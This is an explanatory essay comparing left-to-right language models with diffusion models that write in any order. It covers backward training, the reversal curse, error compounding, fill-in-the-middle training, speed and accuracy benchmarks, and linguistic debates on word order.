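A more basic objection is that the tests assume what they are supposed to show. Each one gives the model text and takes text back, so it cannot reveal anything that text leaves out. This matters little for code, because a program is already a string of characters. Programmers type it and compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run) read it that way. Printed poems are also close to being strings, apart from their layout and sound.

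The objection is strongest for dialogue. The Turing test is a fair test of text messaging, which people do by typing in turns, but a poor test of spoken conversation. A model that could not cope with an interruption or hear doubt in a voice would do no worse on the test, because the text interface rules out both.

Tests that presuppose text are still informative, because text models can fail them, as GPT-4o did in four games out of five. The results can therefore be used to rank text systems, the best of which now do things that earlier ones could not. But the results cannot be used to compare a text system with one that also handles voice or gesture, because the second system could not use those extra abilities in the test.

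The results also can't show whether it matters that the text was written in one direction, because the proof checker, the poetry readers and the interrogators all received finished text. A system that filled in the words in another order and produced the same text would have got the same score. Evidence about one-way writing has to come from tasks where the order makes a difference, such as ending a line on a particular rhyme or filling a gap in the middle of a program.

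## What does reading and writing in one direction cost?

The chain rule is exact in either direction, so in theory a model loses nothing by reading and writing in only one. But a network has to learn the probabilities from examples and calculate each one with limited computation, and a model that has read a fact in one order may be unable to recall it in another.

### Training a model backwards

The simplest way to measure how much direction matters is to train the same network twice, once on ordinary text and once on the same text with the tokens reversed. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) did this in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, keeping everything else identical. Their main models had about 405 million parameters and trained on the equivalent of 27 billion tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. In English, the forward model had a final loss of 2.880 and the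 backward model 2.902, or 0.76% higher. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65%.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the forward model did better than the backward model in all eight languages in their main comparison, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, and in three they added later. The gap grew with model size and context length. Among the smallest English models, with 4.9 million parameters, the backward one was slightly better. They conclude that the difference comes from connections between distant parts of a text, which small models and models with short contexts miss.

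The gap is also small. In English, the forward model gave the correct token about 2% more probability on average. Increasing the model from 162 million to 405 million parameters lowered the forward loss by 0.20, about nine times the gap between directions. The result also favours the usual design, because text was easier to learn in the order people write it.

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that no such gap should exist. The paper's theorem states that the next-token loss on a body of text equals the loss on the reversed text, after some relabelling of tokens and positions. Sahasrabudhe therefore predicts that forward and backward training will produce indistinguishable learning curves, but reports no experiments. The proof reverses the causal mask together with the text, so the network still predicts each word from the words a reader would already have seen, and the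 losses match almost by definition. The theorem doesn't cover the setup used by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who reversed only the text, so their backward network had to predict earlier words from later ones.

Arithmetic gives a clear example of how a gap can arise. Suppose the 81 products from 1 × 1 = 01 to 9 × 9 = 81 are equally likely, and 3 × 4 = 12 is read in both directions. In the forward direction, each factor is one of nine equally likely digits and has a loss of about 2.20, and the answer adds no loss because the factors determine it. In the backward direction, 12 of the 81 products end in 2 (a loss of 1.91), four of those have a 1 before the 2 (1.10), and one of those four has 4 as its second factor (1.39). The first factor is then certain. The total loss is about 4.39 in both directions.

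Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on strings that gave two prime numbers below 100,000 and then their product. There are too many such pairs for a network to memorise. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 17.64 per string in either direction. The forward model's loss was 22.2, because it predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them fairly well. The backward model was given the product first and had to factor it, and its loss was about 30.

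Ordinary prose has no hidden prime factors, so the researchers offer a more speculative explanation for real languages. They argue that when a change to a language is simple to learn forwards, it is usually more complicated to learn backwards. People learn languages forwards, so the changes that catch on would tend to be simple in that direction. Their experiments with artificial languages fit this account, but they have not tested it on real ones.

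### Next tokens that are hard to compute

Writing forwards can also be the hard direction. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, constructed a language in which every string is a logic puzzle followed by one of its solutions. A puzzle sets conditions on variables that can be 1 (true) or 0 (false). One of their puzzles has four variables and two conditions:

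- A1 is true, or A2 is false, or A3 is true;
- A1 is true, or A4 is false.

The string 1101 makes every variable true except A3, and it satisfies both conditions. Checking this takes a few seconds, no matter how the solver found the answer.

Suppose a model has just read the puzzle and must give the probability that the solution starts with 1. All solutions to a puzzle are equally likely in this language, so the probability is the share of solutions that start with 1. Of the 16 ways to set four variables, 11 satisfy the conditions, and 8 of those start with 1, so the probability is 8/11, about 0.73. With 100 variables, there would be about 10^30 settings to consider.

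Many puzzles have shortcuts, but Lin and colleagues show that no one-way model of reasonable size can get all of these probabilities right. They turn any puzzle into a related one that always has a solution starting with 0 and has one starting with 1 only if the original puzzle can be solved. A model that could tell whether 1 has any chance of coming next could therefore tell, for every puzzle of this kind, whether it has a solution. This problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

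The result depends on an unproved assumption, written NP ⊄ P/poly, that no fast method solves every SAT puzzle, even with the help of a table of precomputed hints. "Fast" here means that the time grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and the size of the table is limited in the same way. The hints play the role of a model's parameters, which is why Lin and colleagues can say that no amount of data or computing during training would remove the limit.

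In October 2026, AI systems refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard form of SAT requires exponential time. Anthropic describes its refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lin and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it requires only that SAT take longer than polynomial time, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential, but is still about 10^30 for 10,000 variables.

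The theorem's implications for ordinary language are less clear. Lin and colleagues think it matters because text is supposed to be logically coherent, and coherence can be as hard to work out as a SAT puzzle. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, objects that such results concern the worst case and don't show what happens in the average case. People don't solve hard SAT puzzles mid-sentence either, so a model could fail on the language of puzzles and still match human writing.

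### What reasoning tokens buy

The order of writing can make a task hard even when the task doesn't ask the model to solve a problem. Suppose the task is to write a large random number followed by its two prime factors. An ordinary program can pick two primes, multiply them and print the product first. A one-way model that can't make notes beforehand has to write the product and then factor it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) concludes that, if factoring large numbers is hard, such a model's output would have almost no overlap with the intended distribution for long enough numbers.

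Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) generalise the example in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. They show that a memoryless model about 2^k times as large can replace a model with k bits of private memory. For 10 bits the factor is about a thousand, which might be tolerable, but for 100 bits it is far too large to be practical. They also show that a system that can insert tokens anywhere needs no memory for the factoring task, since it can write the factors and then put the product in front of them.

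Today's models can use hidden reasoning to pick the primes in the factoring task and multiply them, then write the visible answer in the required order. Lin and colleagues had already proved that this works more generally. A one-way model that writes hidden text before its output can produce exactly the strings of any language whose strings are quick to check, including the language of puzzles and solutions, but hidden text written after the output does not expand what the model can produce.

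When a model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, the probability of the visible answer is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. There are far too many of these to add up, so although the model can still write, nobody can efficiently compute how probable its answer was.

Even with reasoning, a model given a difficult puzzle still has to search for the solution, and each step of the search takes tokens. But reasoning tokens remove the fixed limit on the work a model can do before it commits to an answer. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a model that keeps adding its output to its input can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The proof covers even untrained networks, so it concerns what is possible with enough steps and the right prompt, not what a model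 will do in practice.

### Facts learned in one order

A more ordinary problem, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) call the reversal curse, appears when a model learns a fact. They wrote short statements about invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on them. Thirty facts always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of" a certain film, and another 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked new questions that gave either the name or the description, and counted how many answers matched exactly.

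| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders did not help. The model can reverse a fact when the statement is in the prompt, so the problem is in recalling what it has learned.

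Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its later training may have taught it not to discuss private individuals. So they also tested Llama models that had only been pretrained, and found the same pattern.

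The cause seems to be the training objective. Training on "A is B" improves a model's prediction of B after A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this does not directly improve its prediction of A after B. In principle, the model could use its forward probabilities to find who composed a piece, by trying every candidate name and choosing the one that makes the title most probable. But when it answers a question, it predicts the name directly, and it has not been trained on that prediction.

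Kitouni and colleagues extended the idea in *The Factorization Curse* (2024). They argue that reversal is one case of a broader problem, in which a model that learns to predict the parts of a text in one order fails to learn the same information in other orders. They found that training a model to predict each part from many different combinations of the others helps with this.

Most of the proposed fixes show the model facts in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text both forwards and reversed, but keep names and other chosen phrases intact. A statement about Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models.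 Golovneva and colleagues do not expect larger collections of text to solve the problem, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

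*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy that keeps the one-way design. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds that training with masked words fixes the reversal failure, but apparently because the network stores each direction as a separate fact. If so, this training gives the model practice in the missing direction without teaching it that "A is B" and "B is A" mean the same thing.

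### Filling a gap in the middle

Sometimes the end of a text already exists and the model has to write what comes before it. A programmer may need a missing line filled in in the middle of a file, or a poet may have already chosen the last word of a line.

A one-way model that writes forwards and then forces a required ending can produce sentences in the wrong proportions. In the three-sentence language of dogs and cats, suppose the last word must be "sleep". Half of all sentences begin with "dogs", but only one sixth of those ending in "sleep" do. A program that draws the first word from the forward probabilities and then forces the ending would therefore write "dogs sleep" half the time. To get the proportions right, it would have to take the ending into account when choosing the first word. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the general point that exact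 conditioning on a whole sequence remains hard even when a model can compute each next token quickly.

Fill-in-the-middle training is the usual solution for code. Here is a short Python function with a gap after the equals sign:

```
def mean(numbers):
    total =
    return total / len(numbers)
```

A model that could use only the text before the gap might well write `0` and start a loop to add up the numbers. The last line rules this out, because it uses the total immediately. So developers cut the file into three pieces and rearrange them into a single string:

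1. a marker for the prefix, then the code up to the equals sign;
2. a marker for the suffix, then the line that begins with `return`;
3. a marker for the middle, then the missing code, `sum(numbers)`, and an end marker.

The model reads this string from left to right with the causal mask still on. By the time it writes the middle, the suffix is already among the earlier tokens. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), OpenAI researchers rearranged a large share of the training documents in this way and found that the models remained just as good at ordinary left-to-right prediction. A one-way model can therefore use later text if someone moves that text ahead of the middle.

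An older approach let the network read in both directions. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, had no causal mask and learned by predicting hidden words in a sentence. BERT and its successors were for a time the standard choice for sorting documents and finding answers in a passage. They were awkward for writing, however, because a model trained to use the words on both sides of a gap has no natural way to continue a text when no words follow yet.

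In 2022, Thomas Wang and colleagues compared the main designs at about 5 billion parameters. They trained one-way and two-way networks either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks, then tested them on tasks without giving any examples. Straight after pretraining, the one-way models trained on next-token prediction did best. After further training on many tasks, the best models were two-way readers that had learned by filling in blanks. The first result came in the setting that mattered most for a general text generator, but the experiment gave no reason to think that one-way reading is better in itself.

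### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that one-way writing cannot work. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

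The arithmetic is correct. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is right about 0.004% of the time. But the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever repairs an error, as Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. LeCun himself accepted in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

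The premise about repair matters most. Miranda suggests an alternative model in which a text can go off track and recover. If a text on track goes wrong at 1% of steps and a text off track recovers at 10% of steps, the chance of being on track would level off at about 91% (0.10 ÷ 0.11) as the text grew longer. Miranda proposes fitting both models to real systems whose work a program can check, but has not yet reported results.

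A one-way model can correct an error in later text, and agents and models that reason before they answer routinely do so. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an online discussion of the argument, considered "inner monologue works" a sufficient reply.

Even without repair, accuracy may decline more slowly than the formula suggests. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens account for most of the risk of error, and that their number grows more slowly than the text. If 20 of 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1% and the rest had a rate of 0.001%, the whole text would be correct 81% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on key tokens being rare in long texts.

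Errors do accumulate on some tasks. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with a single correct output. They argue that the model writes a wrong token when small inaccuracies in attention add up past a threshold. Their formula, which has only two adjustable numbers, predicted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, though not all. They also found ways of writing prompts that lowered the error rate.

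For longer work, the best evidence comes from METR's tests of software agents. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that METR's data fitted well with a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of the two-hour tasks, which is the same kind of curve as LeCun's. Ord later concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which quotes him, argues that the data cannot show this.

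The problem is that tasks differ, so the overall failure rate can fall over time even if the rate for each task stays constant. Imagine that an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of half the tasks and a 10% chance in each hour of the others. In the first hour, it fails on 30% of all tasks. Most of those are hard, so the remaining tasks are easier on average, and the failure rate drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third.

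Neither curve sets a fixed limit on what these models can do, because their design does not fix the error rate. LeCun's formula shows that a model with a fixed error rate will fail on long enough answers, but developers have kept lowering the rate. Under Ord's original account, halving the failure rate doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Since August 2025, that length has grown from about two hours to about a working week.

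### Choosing the rhyme first

In his lecture, LeCun also claimed that large language models cannot plan their answers. This sounds plausible because they produce only one token at each step. A rhyming couplet is a good test because the second line has to end on a particular sound. A model with no plan would write most of that line before choosing a word that rhymed and fit.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote such a couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". They found that before the model wrote any of the second line, its activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended with "rabbit".

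The researchers also changed this activity to test whether it affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. The planned word was therefore influencing the words that came before it.

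This does not conflict with next-token prediction. The causal mask stops a network from reading future tokens, but the internal representations it computes at the end of the first line feed into every later prediction through attention. Training adjusts those representations to improve the later predictions, so the network can learn to prepare for a word several positions ahead.

The experiment covers plans that are one line long, in one fairly small model. A novelist who changes the ending can go back and add a clue to the first chapter, but a one-way model has to write that chapter again.

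## Would a model that writes in any order do better?

A one-way model must choose each token before it writes the next. A diffusion language model starts with a stretch of blanks or random tokens and improves all of it over several passes, so the end of a sentence can take shape before the beginning. Researchers hope that such models will write faster, learn more from scarce training text, and do better on tasks where a later part of the text constrains an earlier one. The evidence is stronger for some of these hopes than for others.

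### Learning to fill in blanks

The most common type is masked diffusion. For each training text, the software picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and blanks out each token with probability t. The network then predicts the missing tokens. It has no causal mask, so it can use the words on both sides of each blank. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, but only the blanks count. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) divides this loss by t, so that texts with few blanks count as much as texts with many.

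BERT also learned by filling in blanks, but its training always hid the same share of the words. A diffusion model is trained with every share hidden, from almost none to all, so it can start from a text that is all blanks.

Suppose a user asks for an English translation of "Les clés sont sur la table", and the software adds seven blanks after the request. On each pass, the network predicts a token for every blank. The software keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next pass.

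| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | `_ _ _ _ _ _ _` |
| 1 | `The _ _ _ _ table .` |
| 2 | `The keys _ on the table .` |
| 3 | `The keys are on the table .` |

On the third pass, the model can use "keys" on the left and "on the table" on the right to choose "are". A one-way model would need seven passes to write these seven tokens.

Filling every blank in a single pass would be faster still, but the network would choose each word independently of the others. In the three-sentence language of dogs and cats, the first blank is "dogs" or "cats" with equal probability, and the second is "bark" with probability 0.4. Filling both at once would therefore produce "cats bark" 20% of the time, although that sentence never occurs. With two passes, the network could fill in "sleep" first and then choose "cats" with the correct probability of 5/6. Filling one blank per pass applies the chain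 rule in a different order, which is exact but loses the speed advantage of filling several at once.

Real models show the same trade-off. In *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes and found that models did badly at mathematics and programming when given few passes. Programming scores kept rising until the models had one pass for every token.

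### Blocks, random tokens and continuous noise

Masked diffusion over a whole text takes a lot of computation, because the network has to process all of it on every pass. Bertolani and colleagues found that Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, used about 1,200 times as much computation to answer school mathematics problems as Qwen3-8B, a one-way model of similar size.

Block diffusion reduces this cost by cutting the text into blocks, writing the blocks from left to right and filling each one by diffusion. The chain rule then applies to blocks instead of tokens:

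p(text) = p(block 1) × p(block 2 | block 1) × p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

The software processes each finished block once and stores the result. Fast-dLLM, a block model in the same comparison, used only 1.7 times as much computation as Qwen3-8B. But a block model can't use later blocks when writing earlier ones. With blocks of four tokens, it would have to finish "The keys are on" before starting "the table". The method becomes an ordinary one-way model if each block is one token, and full masked diffusion if one block covers the whole text.

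In the masked diffusion described above, a blank stays filled once the software accepts a word for it. Some models start from random tokens instead, which lets them revise their choices. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts each block as 256 random tokens. On every pass, the software accepts the most certain predictions and fills the other positions with new random tokens. The model can still change an accepted token on a later pass, until the block is finished.

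Continuous diffusion turns each token into a list of numbers, adds random noise and trains the network to remove it. This lets the text change gradually instead of jumping from one word to another. However, the software has to convert the numbers back into tokens, and Bertolani and colleagues note that a small change in the numbers can make a large difference to the meaning. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) describes a recent revival of this approach, after methods that work directly on tokens had largely replaced it. One recent model, introduced in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively*, still needs 20 times as much computation as autoregressive models.

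### Speed for one user and for many

DiffusionGemma is a useful test of speed because it can be compared with the one-way model it was trained from. Google DeepMind further trained Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive model, to write by diffusion, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. The new model writes a block in about 12 passes and produces about 20 tokens per pass.

On the same chip, a pass takes DiffusionGemma about 13.6 milliseconds, compared with about 4.9 for its parent, Gemma 4. But Gemma 4 produces only one token per pass, while DiffusionGemma produces many, averaging about 0.7 milliseconds per token. For a single user, DiffusionGemma averaged 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma 4 used a method of guessing tokens ahead.

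This works because a chip serving one person spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, which leaves its computing units mostly idle. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that the chip can produce 256 tokens for one user instead of one token for each of 256 users. When many people use the model at once, less capacity is idle. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 began to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, which Google had not yet tuned for heavy use.

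DiffusionGemma is also less accurate than its parent. The table gives scores as percentages, with hidden reasoning turned on. The middle column shows DiffusionGemma run as an ordinary one-way model, which its parameters still allow.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
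| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |

The same parameters did better on all five tests when used to write from left to right than by diffusion. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the parameters came from a one-way model and the later training favoured finishing in few passes. Answers written by diffusion were also shorter, averaging about 4,000 tokens compared with 5,200 for those written one token at a time. In the launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, Flennerhag calls the autoregressive Gemma 4 models the standard for high-quality output.

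Mercury 2, a closed model from Inception Labs, shows that diffusion can score higher. In Google DeepMind's tests, it got 91.7% on AIME and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, slightly ahead of Gemma 4 on both, and wrote about 600 tokens per second. It trailed Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond, with 75.2%. Inception Labs has not said how large the model is, so outsiders can't tell how much of its score comes from the design.

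### Drafting by diffusion, checking in order

Diffusion can also speed up a one-way model without changing what it writes. In speculative decoding, a fast system such as a diffusion model drafts several tokens, and the one-way model checks them in a single pass. It can do this because the drafted tokens already exist, as the whole text does during training.

The check compares probabilities. Suppose that after "The keys", the one-way model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "were" 0.2, but the drafting system gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software accepts every draft of "are". It accepts "were" half the time, since 0.2 ÷ 0.4 is one half, and otherwise replaces it with "are". The final text therefore has "are" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as in the one-way model. After a rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft.

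Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, put both parts into one network, called Uno. They first train ordinary parameters by next-token prediction, then freeze them and train a small set of extra parameters to draft blocks by diffusion. The 8-billion-parameter version was about 2.2 times as fast as its one-way base for a single user, and 1.5 times as fast with 64 simultaneous requests, the most the base could handle on one chip.

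In their tests, DiffusionGemma was still about twice as fast as Uno for one user, producing 836 tokens per second to Uno's 405. At full load, Uno produced 5,255 tokens per second and DiffusionGemma 1,136. Uno also fixed 68.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, while DiffusionGemma fixed 18.7%. Since the two models had different training data, that gap cannot all be due to the way they write.

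Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) combines the approaches differently, by training one set of parameters on both objectives, so the model can write one token at a time, by diffusion, or by drafting and checking its own text. Nvidia reports that the 8-billion-parameter version matches Qwen3-8B's accuracy at four times the throughput. When rival teams tested the 14-billion-parameter version, it did poorly on GPQA Diamond, scoring 40.4% in Sahoo and colleagues' tests and 47.0% in Google DeepMind's.

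Diffusion has spread most easily as a method of drafting. *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that developers are using a growing number of diffusion models to draft. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the K2-Horizon models of November 2026, which all learned by next-token prediction and were then given Uno's diffusion parameters for speed. There is therefore good evidence that diffusion can make writing faster, but the speed gains that don't reduce quality come from systems that keep the one-way model's probabilities.

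### Training a diffusion model from scratch

Most of DiffusionGemma's knowledge comes from a one-way model, so we can't use it to judge whether diffusion training alone would work as well. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), was trained with masked diffusion from the start. After training on 2.3 trillion tokens, it was broadly competitive with Llama 3 8B, a one-way model.

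Nie and colleagues trained a successor, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9% on eight tests, while Qwen2.5 7B, a one-way model trained on 18 trillion tokens, averaged 63.3%. Some of this very small lead comes from a new rule for scoring multiple-choice answers, which raised two of iLLaDA's eight results by 0.6 and 2.3 points.

The versions trained to follow instructions were much further apart, with averages of 67.1% for iLLaDA and 77.1% for Qwen2.5. On the programming test HumanEval, the scores were 65.9% and 84.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Qwen2.5's extra training with rewards, which iLLaDA did not have. This is plausible, given how much such training has improved models at code and mathematics, but they have not tested it. They also say they lacked the resources for a fully matched comparison.

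Bertolani and colleagues made a closer comparison, using small models trained on the same web text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The one-way model, GPT-2, scored 21.0, and the four diffusion models between 24.4 and 36.8. The figures are not strictly comparable, because diffusion training minimises an upper bound on the loss, and the true loss may be lower. Still, they give no sign that writing in any order makes ordinary text easier to predict.

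### Learning from scarce data

The case for diffusion is stronger when there is little training text. A one-way model gets seven prediction tasks from a seven-token sentence, one for each token given those before it. Masked diffusion can mask the same sentence in 2^7 = 128 ways, so the network can train on it many times with a different prediction task each time.

Ni and colleagues tested this by training diffusion models and one-way models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 96 billion tokens in total. They varied how many of those tokens were unique and repeated the text to make up the rest. With 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion models overtook the one-way models during training. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a one-way model trained on 1.5 billion. When all 96 billion tokens were unique, the one-way model finished ahead.

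In another run, a diffusion model made 480 training passes over the same billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and the one-way model scored 41%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 33% and 29%. Guessing would give 25% on both tests, so the HellaSwag result is much more convincing.

The one-way models might have done worse only because they were trained repeatedly on identical text. To check this, Ni and colleagues blanked out some of the models' input at random, and in other runs switched off some of the network's internal units. Both changes helped, but neither closed the gap.

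A larger pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters each, also trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model overtook the other model on one programming test early in training, but on a second test only near the end.

These controlled comparisons support the claim about scarce data better than the tests of finished products do. But Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion needs more than 100 times as much computation in training to reach its full potential. A developer with trillions of tokens of English has little reason to use that much. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a language with few written records, or for clinical notes, if the developer can manage the greater risk that a model memorises text it has been trained on hundreds of times.

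### Constraints that run backwards

To overcome the reversal curse or fill a gap in the middle of a program, a model needs to predict earlier text from later text. Masked diffusion models are regularly trained to do this. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA avoids the reversal curse and did better than GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order.

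In Sudoku, the digit in the top left corner may depend on digits lower down that the solver has not yet worked out. A one-way model that writes the grid directly has to start with that corner, however hard it is, while a diffusion model can start wherever only one digit fits. In Bertolani and colleagues' tests, the diffusion model Dream solved 75% of puzzles and the one-way model Qwen3-8B solved 8%. Qwen3-8B beat Dream on all seven other tests, which covered language, knowledge, mathematics, code and translation.

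Two of the three models that write in blocks or short windows solved no more than 2% of the puzzles, so the advantage seems to depend on revising the whole grid together. The advantage also has to be learned, as DiffusionGemma solved none until Google DeepMind trained it on Sudoku, and then it solved 84%.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares masked diffusion models with one-way models on three artificial tasks. The diffusion models did better on Sudoku, but they did not reliably learn to infer a numerical rule from a list of examples, which the one-way models learned without trouble. The diffusion models' results were also unstable when finding a path through a network of points.

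Wang and colleagues then built a hybrid called Jigsaw, which writes each block from left to right but picks the block it is most certain about next. It was as stable as a one-way model on the numerical task and still did well on Sudoku. For these two tasks, then, a model needed to choose which block to write next, but not the order of the tokens within it.

Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4, a one-way model, and DiffusionGemma to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer before the working, with hidden reasoning turned off. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 as the working took shape below, and finished in five passes. A one-way model can get some of the same benefit by reasoning before it answers.

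With hidden reasoning on, Gemma 4 could work through a problem before answering. Writing out its reasoning first also helps DiffusionGemma, raising its AIME score from 50.8% to 69.1%, so revising a block does not replace working through a problem at length. The evidence for better handling of backward constraints is strong for puzzles like Sudoku but weak for ordinary writing.

Diffusion models drop only the one-way order, and even continuous diffusion begins and ends with a string of tokens. A Sudoku grid has rows, columns and boxes, but a language model receives it as a line of digits, where vertically adjacent cells are about nine digits apart. The network has to learn from examples that those cells share a column.

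## Is language itself a string, and do people process it as one?

Many linguists think a line of words hides the structure of a sentence, because grammar groups words into phrases and puts phrases inside other phrases. Writing a Sudoku grid as a line of digits hides its columns in a similar way.

### A line in time and phrases inside phrases

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure treated the linear order of speech as a basic principle of language. In the *Course in General Linguistics*, which colleagues compiled from his lectures and published in 1916, he argued that the sounds of speech exist only in time and so form a chain. He contrasted them with visual signals, such as ships' flags, which can show several things at once.

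From the 1950s, the American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the rules of grammar do not operate on this chain. The usual example is how English forms questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a learner who had heard only short sentences might conclude that English moves the third word to the front. That rule fails for "The man in the hat is happy". Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, considers several rules based on word order and finds a counterexample to each. The table shows the results of three rules, with an asterisk marking the ungrammatical ones.

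| Statement | Move the first "is" | Move the last "is" | Move the main clause's "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is happy. | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man who is tall is happy. | *Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |
| The man is near a dog that is asleep. | Is the man near a dog that is asleep? | *Is the man is near a dog that asleep? | Is the man near a dog that is asleep? |

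Only the rule in the last column always works, and it depends on how the words group together. Brackets show the grouping in "[The man [who is tall]] is happy". The clause "who is tall" is part of the subject, so its "is" doesn't move. Hunter notes that rules like this occur throughout human languages, while linguists know of no language with a rule that works only by counting words.

Saussure and Chomsky can both be right, because Saussure was describing the form in which words reach a listener and Chomsky was describing the relations between them. The disagreement over language models is about whether a system that receives only the sequence of words can recover those relations.

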